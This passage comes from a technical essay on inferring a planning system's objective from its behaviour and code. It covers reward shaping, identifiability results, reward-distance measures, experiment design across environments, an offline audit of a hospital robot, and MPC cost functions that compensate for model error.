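Here λ = 1/β is the weight on the bonus for unpredictability, and v can be any function of the state, so the reward has one free number per state. We can check this by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n values undetermined.

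The function v is the agent's value function, its expected total from each state onwards. The policy alone can't separate what the agent gains now from what it expects later. If the auditor sets v to zero, the formula gives λ log π(a|s), which is the policy again on a different scale. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead, a poor assumption for a planner.

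### Continuous states and other ways of discounting

These results assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the analysis of agents with an entropy bonus to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a finite horizon. If the dynamics and the distribution of starting states are fixed, the reward is still identifiable only up to shaping and changes on state-action pairs that occur with probability zero, so the ambiguity remains in continuous spaces.

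Their result is more useful when the reward is a weighted sum of known terms, as it is in many planners. The combinations of weights that an auditor can't infer from behaviour are exactly those that a certain matrix maps to zero. These combinations don't depend on the true weights, so an auditor who knows the terms and the dynamics could find them before watching the system.

Ordinary discounting multiplies the weight on a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that weight the future in other ways. One is hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better. It can give a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. At the start,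 joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks like the best plan. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. One alternative, which Skalse and Abate call bounded planning, gives full weight to rewards within a fixed number of steps and none to later ones. An MPC system with no discounting or terminal cost weights rewards this way each time it replans.

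"Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting" proves that the behaviour of such agents generally does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. An auditor could still find a reward that reproduces the planner's actions in its present setting, but might not be able to work out what the planner's actual objective would favour over the whole task. That would matter if engineers later gave the planner a longer horizon.

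### When the dynamics change

The derivation of potential shaping does not use the transition probabilities. So if R and R' differ only by a potential-shaping term defined on transitions, they produce the same optimal behaviour under any dynamics, as long as γ and the sets of states and actions stay the same. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal behaviour under these conditions.

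Redistributing the reward can change which action is best when the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose the hospital gets busier and the chance of bumping into the patient rises from 1% to 2%. Under the engineers' reward, squeezing past is now worth 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so the robot keeps taking the detour, which is worth 0.5. Under the redistributed reward, squeezing past is worth +1, which is more than the detour. An auditor who had recovered the redistributed reward would wrongly predict that the robot starts squeezing past patients when the risk of bumping into them rises.

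Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any state and action whose transition probabilities change, the reward can be redistributed to have any expected value under the new dynamics while remaining consistent with the old behaviour. Unless the auditor can restrict the form of the reward, the record of old behaviour places no limit on that expected value.

Shaping can also stop being harmless when it is built into a reward that depends only on the state and action. Such a reward can't depend on the actual next state, so it uses that state's average potential under the old transition probabilities, like the expected v(s') in Cao and colleagues' formula. The vehicle's cost Q' was of this kind, so it stopped matching Q when the vehicle acted half as often and those probabilities changed.

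The hospital robot shows how large the error can be. Suppose it is a maximum causal entropy agent with λ = 1, so it takes C 73% of the time. Setting v to zero gives a reward of −0.31 for choosing C, −1.31 for choosing B, and zero for reaching the ward. This reward reproduces the robot's behaviour exactly. Now suppose someone locks a door in C, so that choosing C still loses the robot 1 point but returns it to A. Under the engineers' reward, the robot would choose B about 93% of the time, but the recovered reward predicts that it will still choose C 73% of the time.

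Changing a reward function in a way that preserves only the set of optimal actions can also lead to bad behaviour when the available options change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A, but if A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, which the user likes least.

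As with the vehicle's two time steps, observing the system under several dynamics or discount factors can help an auditor tell such rewards apart.

### Canonical forms and distances

Because harmless changes can make equivalent rewards look very different, an auditor comparing a stated objective with a recovered one needs a way to remove those changes first. Gleave and colleagues do this with a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

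C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ E[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γ E[R(S, A, S')]

The capital letters inside the averages E stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the auditor chooses. For the shaping bonus at B, suppose the four states (A, B, C and the ward) are equally likely, so the average potential is 2.5. The bonus for entering B is 9. The average bonus for a random move is −7.75 from B, 2.25 from A, and −0.25 from a random state. The canonical form is

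9 + 0.9 × (−7.75) − 2.25 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0,

so the bonus disappears.

The EPIC distance then compares two canonical rewards by their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions. It equals √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposite rewards. In a small grid, the distance was 0 between a reward paid only at the goal and a rescaled, shaped version that looked quite different. It was 0.27 between two rewards that favour different routes when the floor is slippery. Those two rewards favour the same route when the floor is dry and the agent moves reliably, so comparing policies there would not have distinguished them.

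Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much worse the optimal policy for one can score on the other, even when the environment's dynamics change. The limit scales with 16/(1 − γ), which is 160 when γ is 0.9, so it guarantees little unless the distance is tiny.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards in four ways, measured how far each was from the true reward, and trained new agents on each one, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. They also wrote a trick reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

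| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Score, original maze | Score, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
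| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

A distance closer to zero is better. For the four learned rewards, the distance correctly separated those that worked in the new maze from those that didn't. Mirage got a misleadingly low distance when the transitions came from random moves alone, because random moves rarely reach the spot. Adding expert moves got the agent round the wall often enough to reveal the difference.

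The adversarial IRL results are a reason for caution about recovered objectives in general. Adversarial IRL trains a reward and a policy together, and the policies it produced did well in the original maze, scoring −5.4 and −5.1. But new agents trained on the same rewards failed in that maze. Even when the policy trained with a reward imitates the expert very well, the reward can be ineffective as an objective for agents that visit different states.

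*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* includes physically impossible transitions in the canonical form because new dynamics might make them possible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data, and proposes an alternative distance called DARD. This problem matters less for a formula that engineers wrote by hand, which has a definite value everywhere. *STARC* (2023) gives a general framework for such distances and shows that EPIC amounts to putting each reward in canonical form, scaling it to a standard size and measuring the distance between the results.

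### Choosing the equivalent that is easiest to read

A distance between rewards is of little use to an auditor who has only one reward to understand. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search the shaped versions of a reward for the one that is easiest to read. They represent the potential Φ with a small network, or a table in simple cases, and train it to make the shaped reward either sparse or smooth. A sparse reward is close to zero on most transitions, so a reader only has to look at a few. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend. The method only needs to evaluate the original reward, however complicated its inner workings are.

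One test used a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square, disguised with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time. It also worked when the original reward favoured a particular path. In the mountain car task, where a car has to get up a hill, the method recovered the original reward exactly, apart from a constant, from two simply disguised versions and greatly simplified a third.

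Rewards learned from data were harder to clarify. In the grid, simplifying the rewards learned from preferences made the goal somewhat easier to see, but they remained noisy, and rewards from adversarial IRL stayed further from the true reward. For mountain car, the simplified rewards were also noisy, though much clearer than the originals. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because their method had removed shaping successfully elsewhere. If a reward still looks strange to an auditor after simplification, shaping is therefore a less likely explanation.

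But the simplest equivalent may not be the most informative. In the hospital example, potentials of 16 at A and 20 in both corridors give a reward of 1 for entering C and 0 for every other possible step, including reaching the ward. No equivalent reward has a smaller total size over the possible steps. This reward is easy to read, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the robot is making a delivery. The value of the delivery now appears only in rewards for steps that the one-way corridors rule out, such as a penalty of 5.6 for turning back from C. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single measure captures readability, and suggest showing the user several versions.

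They also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise, so a learning algorithm may learn different behaviour from two rewards that are equivalent in theory. A planner with a short horizon can behave differently under the two rewards even when its optimiser works correctly. The one-step planner that entered B under R' would enter C under the simplified reward, so an auditor who read only the simplified version would predict the wrong corridor.

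## What access to the planner adds to observing it

All the methods described so far for recovering an objective assume something about how the system turns its objective into actions. The linear-quadratic controllers were exactly optimal, for example, and the robot that took corridor C 73% of the time chose at random in a specified way. Someone with access to the planner can read this rule in the code, while someone who only observes the system has to guess both the rule and the objective, and some wrong guesses fit every possible observation.

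### Separating the objective from the planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming that the person is rational. They model the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers all of the person's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs. For a machine, p would include the dynamics model, the horizon, the optimizer, any bugs and everything else except the objective.

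A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in this analysis knows the environment and the whole policy, and so can predict every action in that environment. But the observer can't rule out any reward function, because every reward function is compatible with π when paired with a planner that ignores its reward and always produces π.

Take the hospital robot, which loses 2 points for entering corridor B and 1 for entering C, gains 20 for reaching the ward, and always takes C. All of these pairs explain its behaviour:

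| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the route with the highest total | R, the engineers' reward |
| Picks the route with the lowest total | −R |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| Always does the same thing, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

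Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate, because they only restate the policy. The second pair is harder to dismiss. Under −R, the route through C totals −17 and the route through B totals −16, so a perfect minimiser takes C. If someone locks a door in C so that it leads back to A, the maximiser of R and the minimiser of −R both switch to B. The two pairs agree in every other environment too, so further observation can't separate them.

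In a machine, the difference between maximising R and minimising −R matters when somebody changes only the planner or only the reward. An engineer who recovered −R and installed it in an ordinary reward-maximising planner would get a robot that avoids the ward. Without such a change, the difference may look like one of notation, since a cost is just a reward with its sign flipped.

More ordinary pairs of planners also cause trouble. As we saw, a room planner with q = r and an infinite horizon behaves exactly like a second planner that looks one step ahead with q = 1.618 r. If engineers give the second planner an infinite horizon too, it will cool a room that is 10 degrees too warm by 7.0 degrees instead of 6.2, while the first will still cool it by 6.2. An outsider could tell the two planners apart with their original horizons by watching them in a different room. If that room also starts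 10 degrees too warm but loses half of its excess heat at each step without any cooling, and both planners have correct models of it, the first cools by 2.7 degrees and the second by 3.1.

The ambiguity matters most when a system seems to make a mistake. The simulated car that stayed behind a slower vehicle had a sensible objective and a short planning horizon. To an outside observer, the same behaviour could equally have come from a long horizon and an objective that favours following other cars. Lengthening the horizon would fix the behaviour only if the short horizon was causing it.

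### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Applying p to R gives π, so every compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy and can't be much simpler than it. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations. Turning (p, R) into its opposite takes two minus signs, so those two pairs are about equally simple.

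The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complex. Thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for things. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

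Simplicity may be a better guide to an engineered planner's goals than to a person's, because a standard optimizer and a short cost formula could well be the shortest description of the planner's behaviour. But the degenerate pairs would be almost as short, so description length would give the auditor little reason to prefer one pair over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply them. People seem to share many such assumptions, which is how they judge each other's motives, but nobody has written down a set that would do the same for an algorithm.

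### Small errors in the assumed behaviour

Skalse and Abate examined mathematically whether an outsider who makes a nearly correct assumption about an agent's planning will infer a nearly correct reward. They did this for the three standard assumptions: that the agent is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a maximum causal entropy agent.

If the assumption of optimality is wrong in any way, the recovered reward may favour the wrong policies. Under the other two assumptions, an auditor can misjudge how random the agent is, because that only rescales the reward. An auditor who assumes Boltzmann rationality and needs only the best policy, not a ranking of all policies, can be wrong about more than the agent's randomness, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

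None of the three is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. Skalse and Abate show that, with such an error, the recovered reward can differ from the true one by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose the robot loses 902 points for entering B and gains 1,020 for moving from B to the ward, while the rewards for C are as before. With γ = 0.9, the route through B is worth −902 + 0.9 × 1,020 = 16, so the robot takes C, which is worth 17. An auditor who assumes γ = 0.91 calculates 26.2 for B and 17.2 for C. The auditor therefore expects a robot with this reward to take B, and rejects the true reward because the robot took C.

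The example needs an objective with huge gains and losses that nearly cancel, which few engineers would write. The theorems describe the worst case and don't show how common large errors are. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the reward. However, they note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have. They cite experiments in which wrong assumptions about behaviour led to large errors and better assumptions reduced them. An outsider's answer may therefore be quite good, but there is no guarantee that it is.

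### What the code settles

An auditor who has the planning code does not have to guess the planner p. The auditor can read the horizon, the discount factor and the search procedure from the code, and can see whether the optimizer maximises or minimises its objective. The auditor can also run the code on any candidate objective and compare the result with the system's behaviour.

Access to the dynamics model is especially useful. A planner chooses actions using its model's predictions, even when they are wrong, whereas an outsider will normally use the best available description of the real world. When the two differ, the outsider has the wrong transition probabilities for the planner, and inference under any of the standard assumptions is not robust to such errors. Suppose a one-step room planner has q = r, but its cooler is worn and delivers only half the cooling requested. When the room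 is 10 degrees too warm, the planner, unaware of the wear, requests 5 degrees of cooling. An outsider who knows about the wear and assumes that the planner does too will infer q = 1.33 r, while an insider who uses the planner's own model will get q = r.

Even with the planner's code, the auditor has to infer the objective from behaviour if the company keeps the weights secret or part of the cost is a neural network that nobody can read. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also shows that behaviour in a single environment cannot distinguish objectives that differ only by potential shaping. If the auditor can read the whole cost function, they still need to check whether it predicts the system's choices. Experiments can help in both cases.

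The code doesn't contain the designers' intentions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies in full to those intentions, but the auditor can at least ask the designers about them.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can place an agent in different environments, each a Markov decision process without its reward. The agent acts optimally in each one, so the experimenter knows the planner p and has to find only the reward R.

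They give two reasons why R might remain unknown. Representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same choices in every environment, like the same price in dollars and in cents. They also put the zero reward in this category, since it is compatible with any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability comes from having seen too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Square y might have no reward, or a smaller one that the agent collects when y is on the way. Moving the walls reveals that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which also shows roughly how much each is worth.

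Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities can remove all experimental unidentifiability. Their procedure has two stages.

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The experimenter sorts the states into pairs. In each pair, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, so its choice shows which it prefers. A single experiment can include every pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter repeats this until one is left, then finds the worst state in the same way.
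2. **Place every other state between them.** In each remaining state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, the experimenter raises α; if it stays, the experimenter lowers it. At the value of α where the agent is indifferent, the state's reward is α times the worst reward plus (1 − α) times the best.

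The second stage also handles all the states at once, with a separate α for each. For d states and an accuracy of ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε). With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1% of the range, finding the best state takes about 10 experiments, finding the worst takes about 10 more, and placing all the others takes about 7.

A planner predicts the consequences of its actions with its dynamics model, so an insider can replace that model with one that has the probabilities an experiment requires and see which action the planner picks. For example, the new model could give a hospital corridor a 0.63 probability of leading to the best room, although nobody could rebuild a real hospital that way.

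The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward can depend on the whole transition, potential shaping leaves optimal behavior the same under any dynamics, so this procedure can't remove it. The proof also doesn't cover a penalty on effort, like the room planner's, unless the state includes the last action.

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy method picks the environment whose least informative outcome would eliminate the largest share of the compatible set. It does nearly as well as the best possible strategy with only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

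They tested an approximate version in 10 × 10 mazes, where the experimenter could place walls but not change anything else. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried still had an error of more than 5 points on its worst square. After 25 mazes, the greedy method reduced this to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method needed 16 mazes to reach 0.97. These are averages over 20 simulations with an optimal agent, in which the experimenter saw its choice in every square. They show the value of choosing tests well, but not how many tests a real planner would need.

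### Changing the discount factor

Changing the discount factor can expose reward shaping that changing the dynamics does not. The shaped reward R' from the hospital example gives 7 points for entering B and 10 for moving from there to the ward. With γ = 0.9, R' leads to the same choices as R. With γ = 0.5, the route through C is worth 9 under both rewards, but the route through B is worth 8 under R and 12 under R'. A robot that chooses with an entropy bonus and λ = 1 would take the route through C 73% of the time under R, but only 5% of the time under R'.

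Cao and colleagues prove that, for agents of this kind, an observer can determine the reward up to an added constant from the policies it produces under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. This works because changing the discount factor or the dynamics changes how immediate and later rewards combine to determine the policy. With n states and k actions, the two policies give nk equations for 2n unknown values, which is usually enough if the actions have varied effects.

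The small hospital doesn't meet this condition. The robot reaches the ward through either corridor, so changing the discount factor can't show whether the delivery is worth 20 points or 2. Letting the robot stay at A instead of delivering would help, because how often it stayed would depend on the delivery's value.

Two settings can also differ enough to distinguish R from R' in theory but not in practice. With γ = 0.89, the robot takes C 73% of the time under R and 71% under R', so it would take about 2,000 trips to tell the two rewards apart with any confidence. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

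The theorem doesn't cover planners that always choose the single best plan. An auditor can still eliminate candidate rewards by changing the discount factor, as with R and R', but shouldn't expect two settings to leave only one candidate.

Later work supports using a few well-chosen environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that a recovered reward can carry over to new environments without being fully identified, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even with unlimited feedback, a reward learned in one environment may not work in another. In its example with two environments, a reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first because the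 second offers fewer ways for outcomes to differ.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain and only a fixed set of dynamics is available. It presents algorithms with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need, which it describes as the first of their kind. An auditor who can run the planner needs only some computing time for each demonstration, so a poor choice of environment matters less than it would with human experts.

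### An objective that holds in every environment

In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant used Amin and Singh's result to propose that an agent's real goal is an objective consistent with the agent's actions in every possible environment. An objective that fits behaviour in only a few environments may be an accident of which ones the observer tried. If an agent seems to pursue X and then does badly at X somewhere new, it may have lost its competence, or it may never have cared about X. An objective that fits in every environment avoids this ambiguity because it is a stable property of the agent.

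Another participant objected that nobody can put "the same agent" in arbitrary environments, because the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is part of how people describe the world. The reply was that anyone who asks about an objective has already drawn such a boundary, since they have to specify whose objective it is. Others thought checking every environment was unrealistic, and doubted that a limited set of variations would include the changes that matter in practice.

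The participant who made the proposal later found a more serious problem with it. An agent can have a goal and still act against it in some conditions, as people who want to be happy often do. Testing such an agent in all conditions might leave only the zero reward, even if the agent pursues one goal quite consistently in some conditions and another goal in others. The participant concluded that anyone making a claim about an agent's internal goal has to state the conditions in which the claim holds. This conclusion is close to the definition of an effective objective, and seems right for planners too. The car with the short horizon had a clear written cost, but no test of its behaviour over whole journeys would have recovered it.

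An auditor can separate agent from environment more easily in a planner than in a person, but still has to choose where to draw the line. The dynamics model, for example, describes the environment but is also part of the system. Replacing it shows how the cost function and the optimizer respond to a given set of predictions. Claims about the deployed robot also need tests with the robot's own model.

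### An offline audit

Suppose a company claims that its delivery robot "keeps half a metre away from people". As before, the planner gives a route 1 penalty point for each second it takes and 50 for passing within half a metre of someone. An auditor with access to the planner can check the claim without moving the robot.

The auditor first copies the exact version of the planner that the hospital will use, including the optimizer's settings, and writes down the situations the claim is supposed to cover. The auditor then turns the claim into predictions and records each one before running the planner, because an auditor can make almost any choice look reasonable afterwards.

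The most useful start states are those where the claim and a rival explanation predict different behavior. One rival is that the robot treats passing close to a patient as equivalent to a 50-second delay. Both explanations predict a detour whenever it adds less than 50 seconds, so no number of such cases can distinguish them. In the tests below, the direct route takes 20 seconds and passes close to a patient.

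| Test | The claim predicts | The planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The detour takes 60 seconds | Detour | Detour (60 points against 70) |
| The detour takes 90 seconds | Detour | Direct route (70 points against 90) |
| The detour takes 90 seconds, and the auditor adds the half-metre rule as a constraint | Detour | Detour (the only route allowed) |
| The detour takes 60 seconds, and the auditor swaps in a model that wrongly predicts the patient will step aside | Detour | Direct route (20 points against 60) |

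The second test shows that the penalty is too small to support the claim. The fourth test shows that a wrong prediction can also lead the robot to act contrary to the claim. The constraint in the third test would fix only the problem with the penalty.

With a real planner, the auditor would often not know at first why a prediction failed, but can narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time. If the planner chooses differently when the optimizer searches for longer, the original search was probably inadequate. The auditor can test the dynamics model by replacing it with an accurate simulator, and the horizon by lengthening it. If the planner still makes the surprising choice after all of these changes, the cost function or the constraints are the likely cause. Several parts may be at fault together, so the auditor should also try some changes in combination.

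The auditor can then revise the claim to "keeps half a metre away unless this takes more than 50 seconds longer" and test it on new situations. Retesting it on the old ones would be weak evidence, since the auditor used them to make the revision. If the cost function is hidden, the auditor can instead start with a set of objectives compatible with the observed behaviour and choose each test to eliminate as many of them as possible.

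### Where the offline audit stops working

The auditor can test only what someone can simulate. It is easy to model a corridor but hard to model how nurses will change their routes after a year of working with the robot. The planner may also be unable to represent some changes. If its state has no entry for a wet floor, the auditor can change how the robot slides but can't include the cause in the planner's state.

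Auditing is also harder when a planner works from camera images, because the encoder, the network that turns an image into a state, may produce the wrong state from an auditor's artificial images. The planner then makes a strange choice because the state is wrong, and the auditor may blame the objective.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) shows how easily this can happen, using a simulated cube task in which one feature of the scene changed at a time. A planner that used the world model LeWM still performed fairly well when the cube's colour or size changed, but a new background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate almost to the 48% that random actions achieve. Planners that used two other world models, DINO-WM and SlotContrast-WM, were hardly affected. An auditor who tested only the LeWM planner on a new background might have concluded that its objective had little to do with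 the cube.

Checking the world model's prediction error may not reveal the problem. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a platform for testing such planners, found that mild visual changes sharply reduced most models' success, and that prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would succeed. A novelty detector might work better. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained a network to recognise when a plan would take the world model outside its training data, and used it to steer the planner away from such plans. An auditor could use a similar detector to flag doubtful test results, but would then need to check the detector for errors too.

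Some planners also keep updating their world model during use, so the model can change after an audit. In the maze experiments in *AdaJEPA* (2026), a planner that did this recovered when the dynamics changed, while one with a fixed model failed. Updating helps the robot perform, but the audit results may no longer apply to the updated model.

Finally, the number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of factors varied. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* (2026) tests planners under seven kinds of image corruption, such as blur and darkening, and under changes to the colour, shape, mass and damping of objects. Three settings for each of these eleven factors give 177,147 combinations. If each run allows 30 rounds of planning, as in that paper, testing every combination could take more than 5 million rounds for a single start state and goal. Changing one factor at a time takes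 only 23 runs, but it misses failures that occur only when factors combine, such as when a heavy object is in a dark room.

An auditor can instead test a random sample of the combinations. If 3,000 random tests produce no wrong predictions, the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Even within it, a robot that makes thousands of decisions a day could make several unpredicted ones each day.

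## Written costs that compensate for model error and short horizons

When a planner does something unexpected, the offline audit treats the cost function, the dynamics model and the horizon as separate possible causes. But engineers can correct the behaviour without fixing the part that caused it. A longer horizon takes more computing time and a better model takes more data, while editing a cost weight takes a few seconds. So engineers often leave the model and the horizon alone and change the cost until the system behaves well. The planner then does what its designers intended only because its written cost differs from the one they had in mind.

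### Three weights for one room

Suppose the designers of the room planner care equally about discomfort and energy, so q = r = 1. With an unlimited horizon and the correct model, x' = x + u, the planner cools the room by 0.618 times x. But the thermostat's cheap processor can only look one step ahead, so the planner has to minimise

u² + w (x + u)²,

where w is the weight on the next state. With w = 1 it cools by only half of x. To match the unlimited planner it needs w = 1.618, the value weight from the Riccati equation, because the cost of everything later has to go into the only future state that the planner considers.

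Now suppose the model is wrong too. The cooler was once worn and delivered half of what the planner requested, so an engineer modeled it as x' = x + 0.5u. Someone has since repaired the cooler, but nobody has updated the model. The planner now cools by 0.5w/(1 + 0.25w) times x, which is 0.618x when w is 1.789.

| Horizon | Model | Weight on the next state | Cooling from 10 degrees too warm |
|---|---|---|---|
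| Unlimited | Correct | 1 | 6.2 |
| One step | Correct | 1 | 5.0 |
| One step | Correct | 1.618 | 6.2 |
| One step | Wrong | 1 | 4.0 |
| One step | Wrong | 1.789 | 6.2 |

An auditor who reads 1.789 in the file might report that the designers value comfort almost 80% more than energy. To recover the real ratio, the auditor needs the horizon and the model, which give the rule u = −0.618x, and a correct description of the room. The earlier formula q/r = k²/(1 − k) then gives 1. This method works only if the tuning found the best rule.

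The compensation also works only under the conditions the engineers tuned it for. If energy becomes twice as important and they double r, the planner should cool by 5 degrees, but with the weight still at 1.789, it cools by 3.7 degrees.

### Gros and Zanon's theorem

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this trick works very generally. Let L(s, a) be the true cost of taking action a in state s. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected total cost that anyone could achieve from s in the real system, and Q*(s, a) the expected total for taking a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. If ŝ' is the next state that the planner's model predicts, the modified cost of a step is

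L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected V*(ŝ')).

Q*(s, a) is L(s, a) plus γ times the expected V* of the real next state, so L̂ equals the true cost L plus a correction. The correction is γ times the difference between the expected future cost from the real next state and the future cost from the state the model predicts. If the model is exact, the difference is zero and L̂ equals L.

The theorem states that a planner with the wrong model, the step cost L̂ and the terminal cost V* chooses the best actions for the real system, whatever its horizon. The proof adds up the modified costs along a predicted path. Each step subtracts γV* of the next predicted state, so we can regroup the sum as

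Q*(s₀, a₀) + γ [Q*(ŝ₁, a₁) − V*(ŝ₁)] + γ² [Q*(ŝ₂, a₂) − V*(ŝ₂)] + …

Each bracket measures how much worse an action is than the best one in that state, so it is never negative and is zero for the best action. Taking the real system's best action in every predicted state therefore minimises all the terms at once. The predicted states may be completely wrong, but the planner carries out only the first action, which it chooses in the real current state.

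For the room with the outdated model, the formula gives

L̂ = x² + 1.618xu + 2.21u²

with a terminal cost of 1.618x². Unlike the single weight 1.789, this works for every horizon. It is also harder to read. The weight on energy has more than doubled, and there is a new term that lowers the cost whenever the system cools a warm room or heats a cold one.

Gros and Zanon's own example is stranger. It happens to be the same room with r = 2, where the best rule is u = −0.5x. Suppose the model is x' = 2x + u, so it predicts that any temperature error will double by itself at each step. The modified cost is then

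−5x² − 4xu + 2u².

The weight on discomfort has changed from 1 to −5, but with a terminal cost of 2x² this planner controls the room perfectly. A reader would probably conclude from the negative weight that somebody wants the room to be as far from its target temperature as possible.

The theorem requires V* to stay finite along the paths that the model predicts under the best policy. Replacing the terminal cost with an unlimited horizon also requires the discounted expected value of V* to shrink to zero along those paths. The example with −5 fails this second condition, because the model predicts that the error will grow by half at each step under the best policy. The usual stabilising solution of the Riccati equation then gives u = −1.33x, which would cool the room by 13.3 degrees when it should cool by 5.

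*Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros, 2022) extends the result to planners that don't discount the future, which engineers often prefer because it is easier to prove them stable. If the true problem does discount the future, the written cost has to change even when the model is exact. It becomes the true cost minus (1 − γ) times the expected V* of the next state. For the room with q = r = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is roughly x² + u² − 0.16(x + u)².

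In one of their tests, an investment problem, the model understates the next state by 20% and the planner still makes the best decisions. It is a weak test because the future cost depends on the logarithm of the state, so the model's error adds the same constant to every plan and needs no correction. Their pendulum problem is a better test. The model is linear, ignores random shaking and starts with the wrong pendulum length, but the exact modified costs, which the researchers computed numerically, still reproduced the best policy.

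### Learning the correction

Nobody would normally compute L̂ from the formula, because that requires V* and the real dynamics, and anyone who had both would not need the planner. Gros and Zanon also acknowledge that in most realistic problems no cost function of a manageable form equals L̂. They instead use reinforcement learning to adjust the planner's parameters to improve its results on the real system.

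The researchers tested this on a simulated evaporation plant whose product must reach a minimum concentration. The planner tuned by learning kept the concentration higher than one tuned on the model alone, as a margin against random disturbances, and reduced the cost by about 7%. When they made the simulated plant identical to the model, learning barely changed the parameters, as the theorem suggests.

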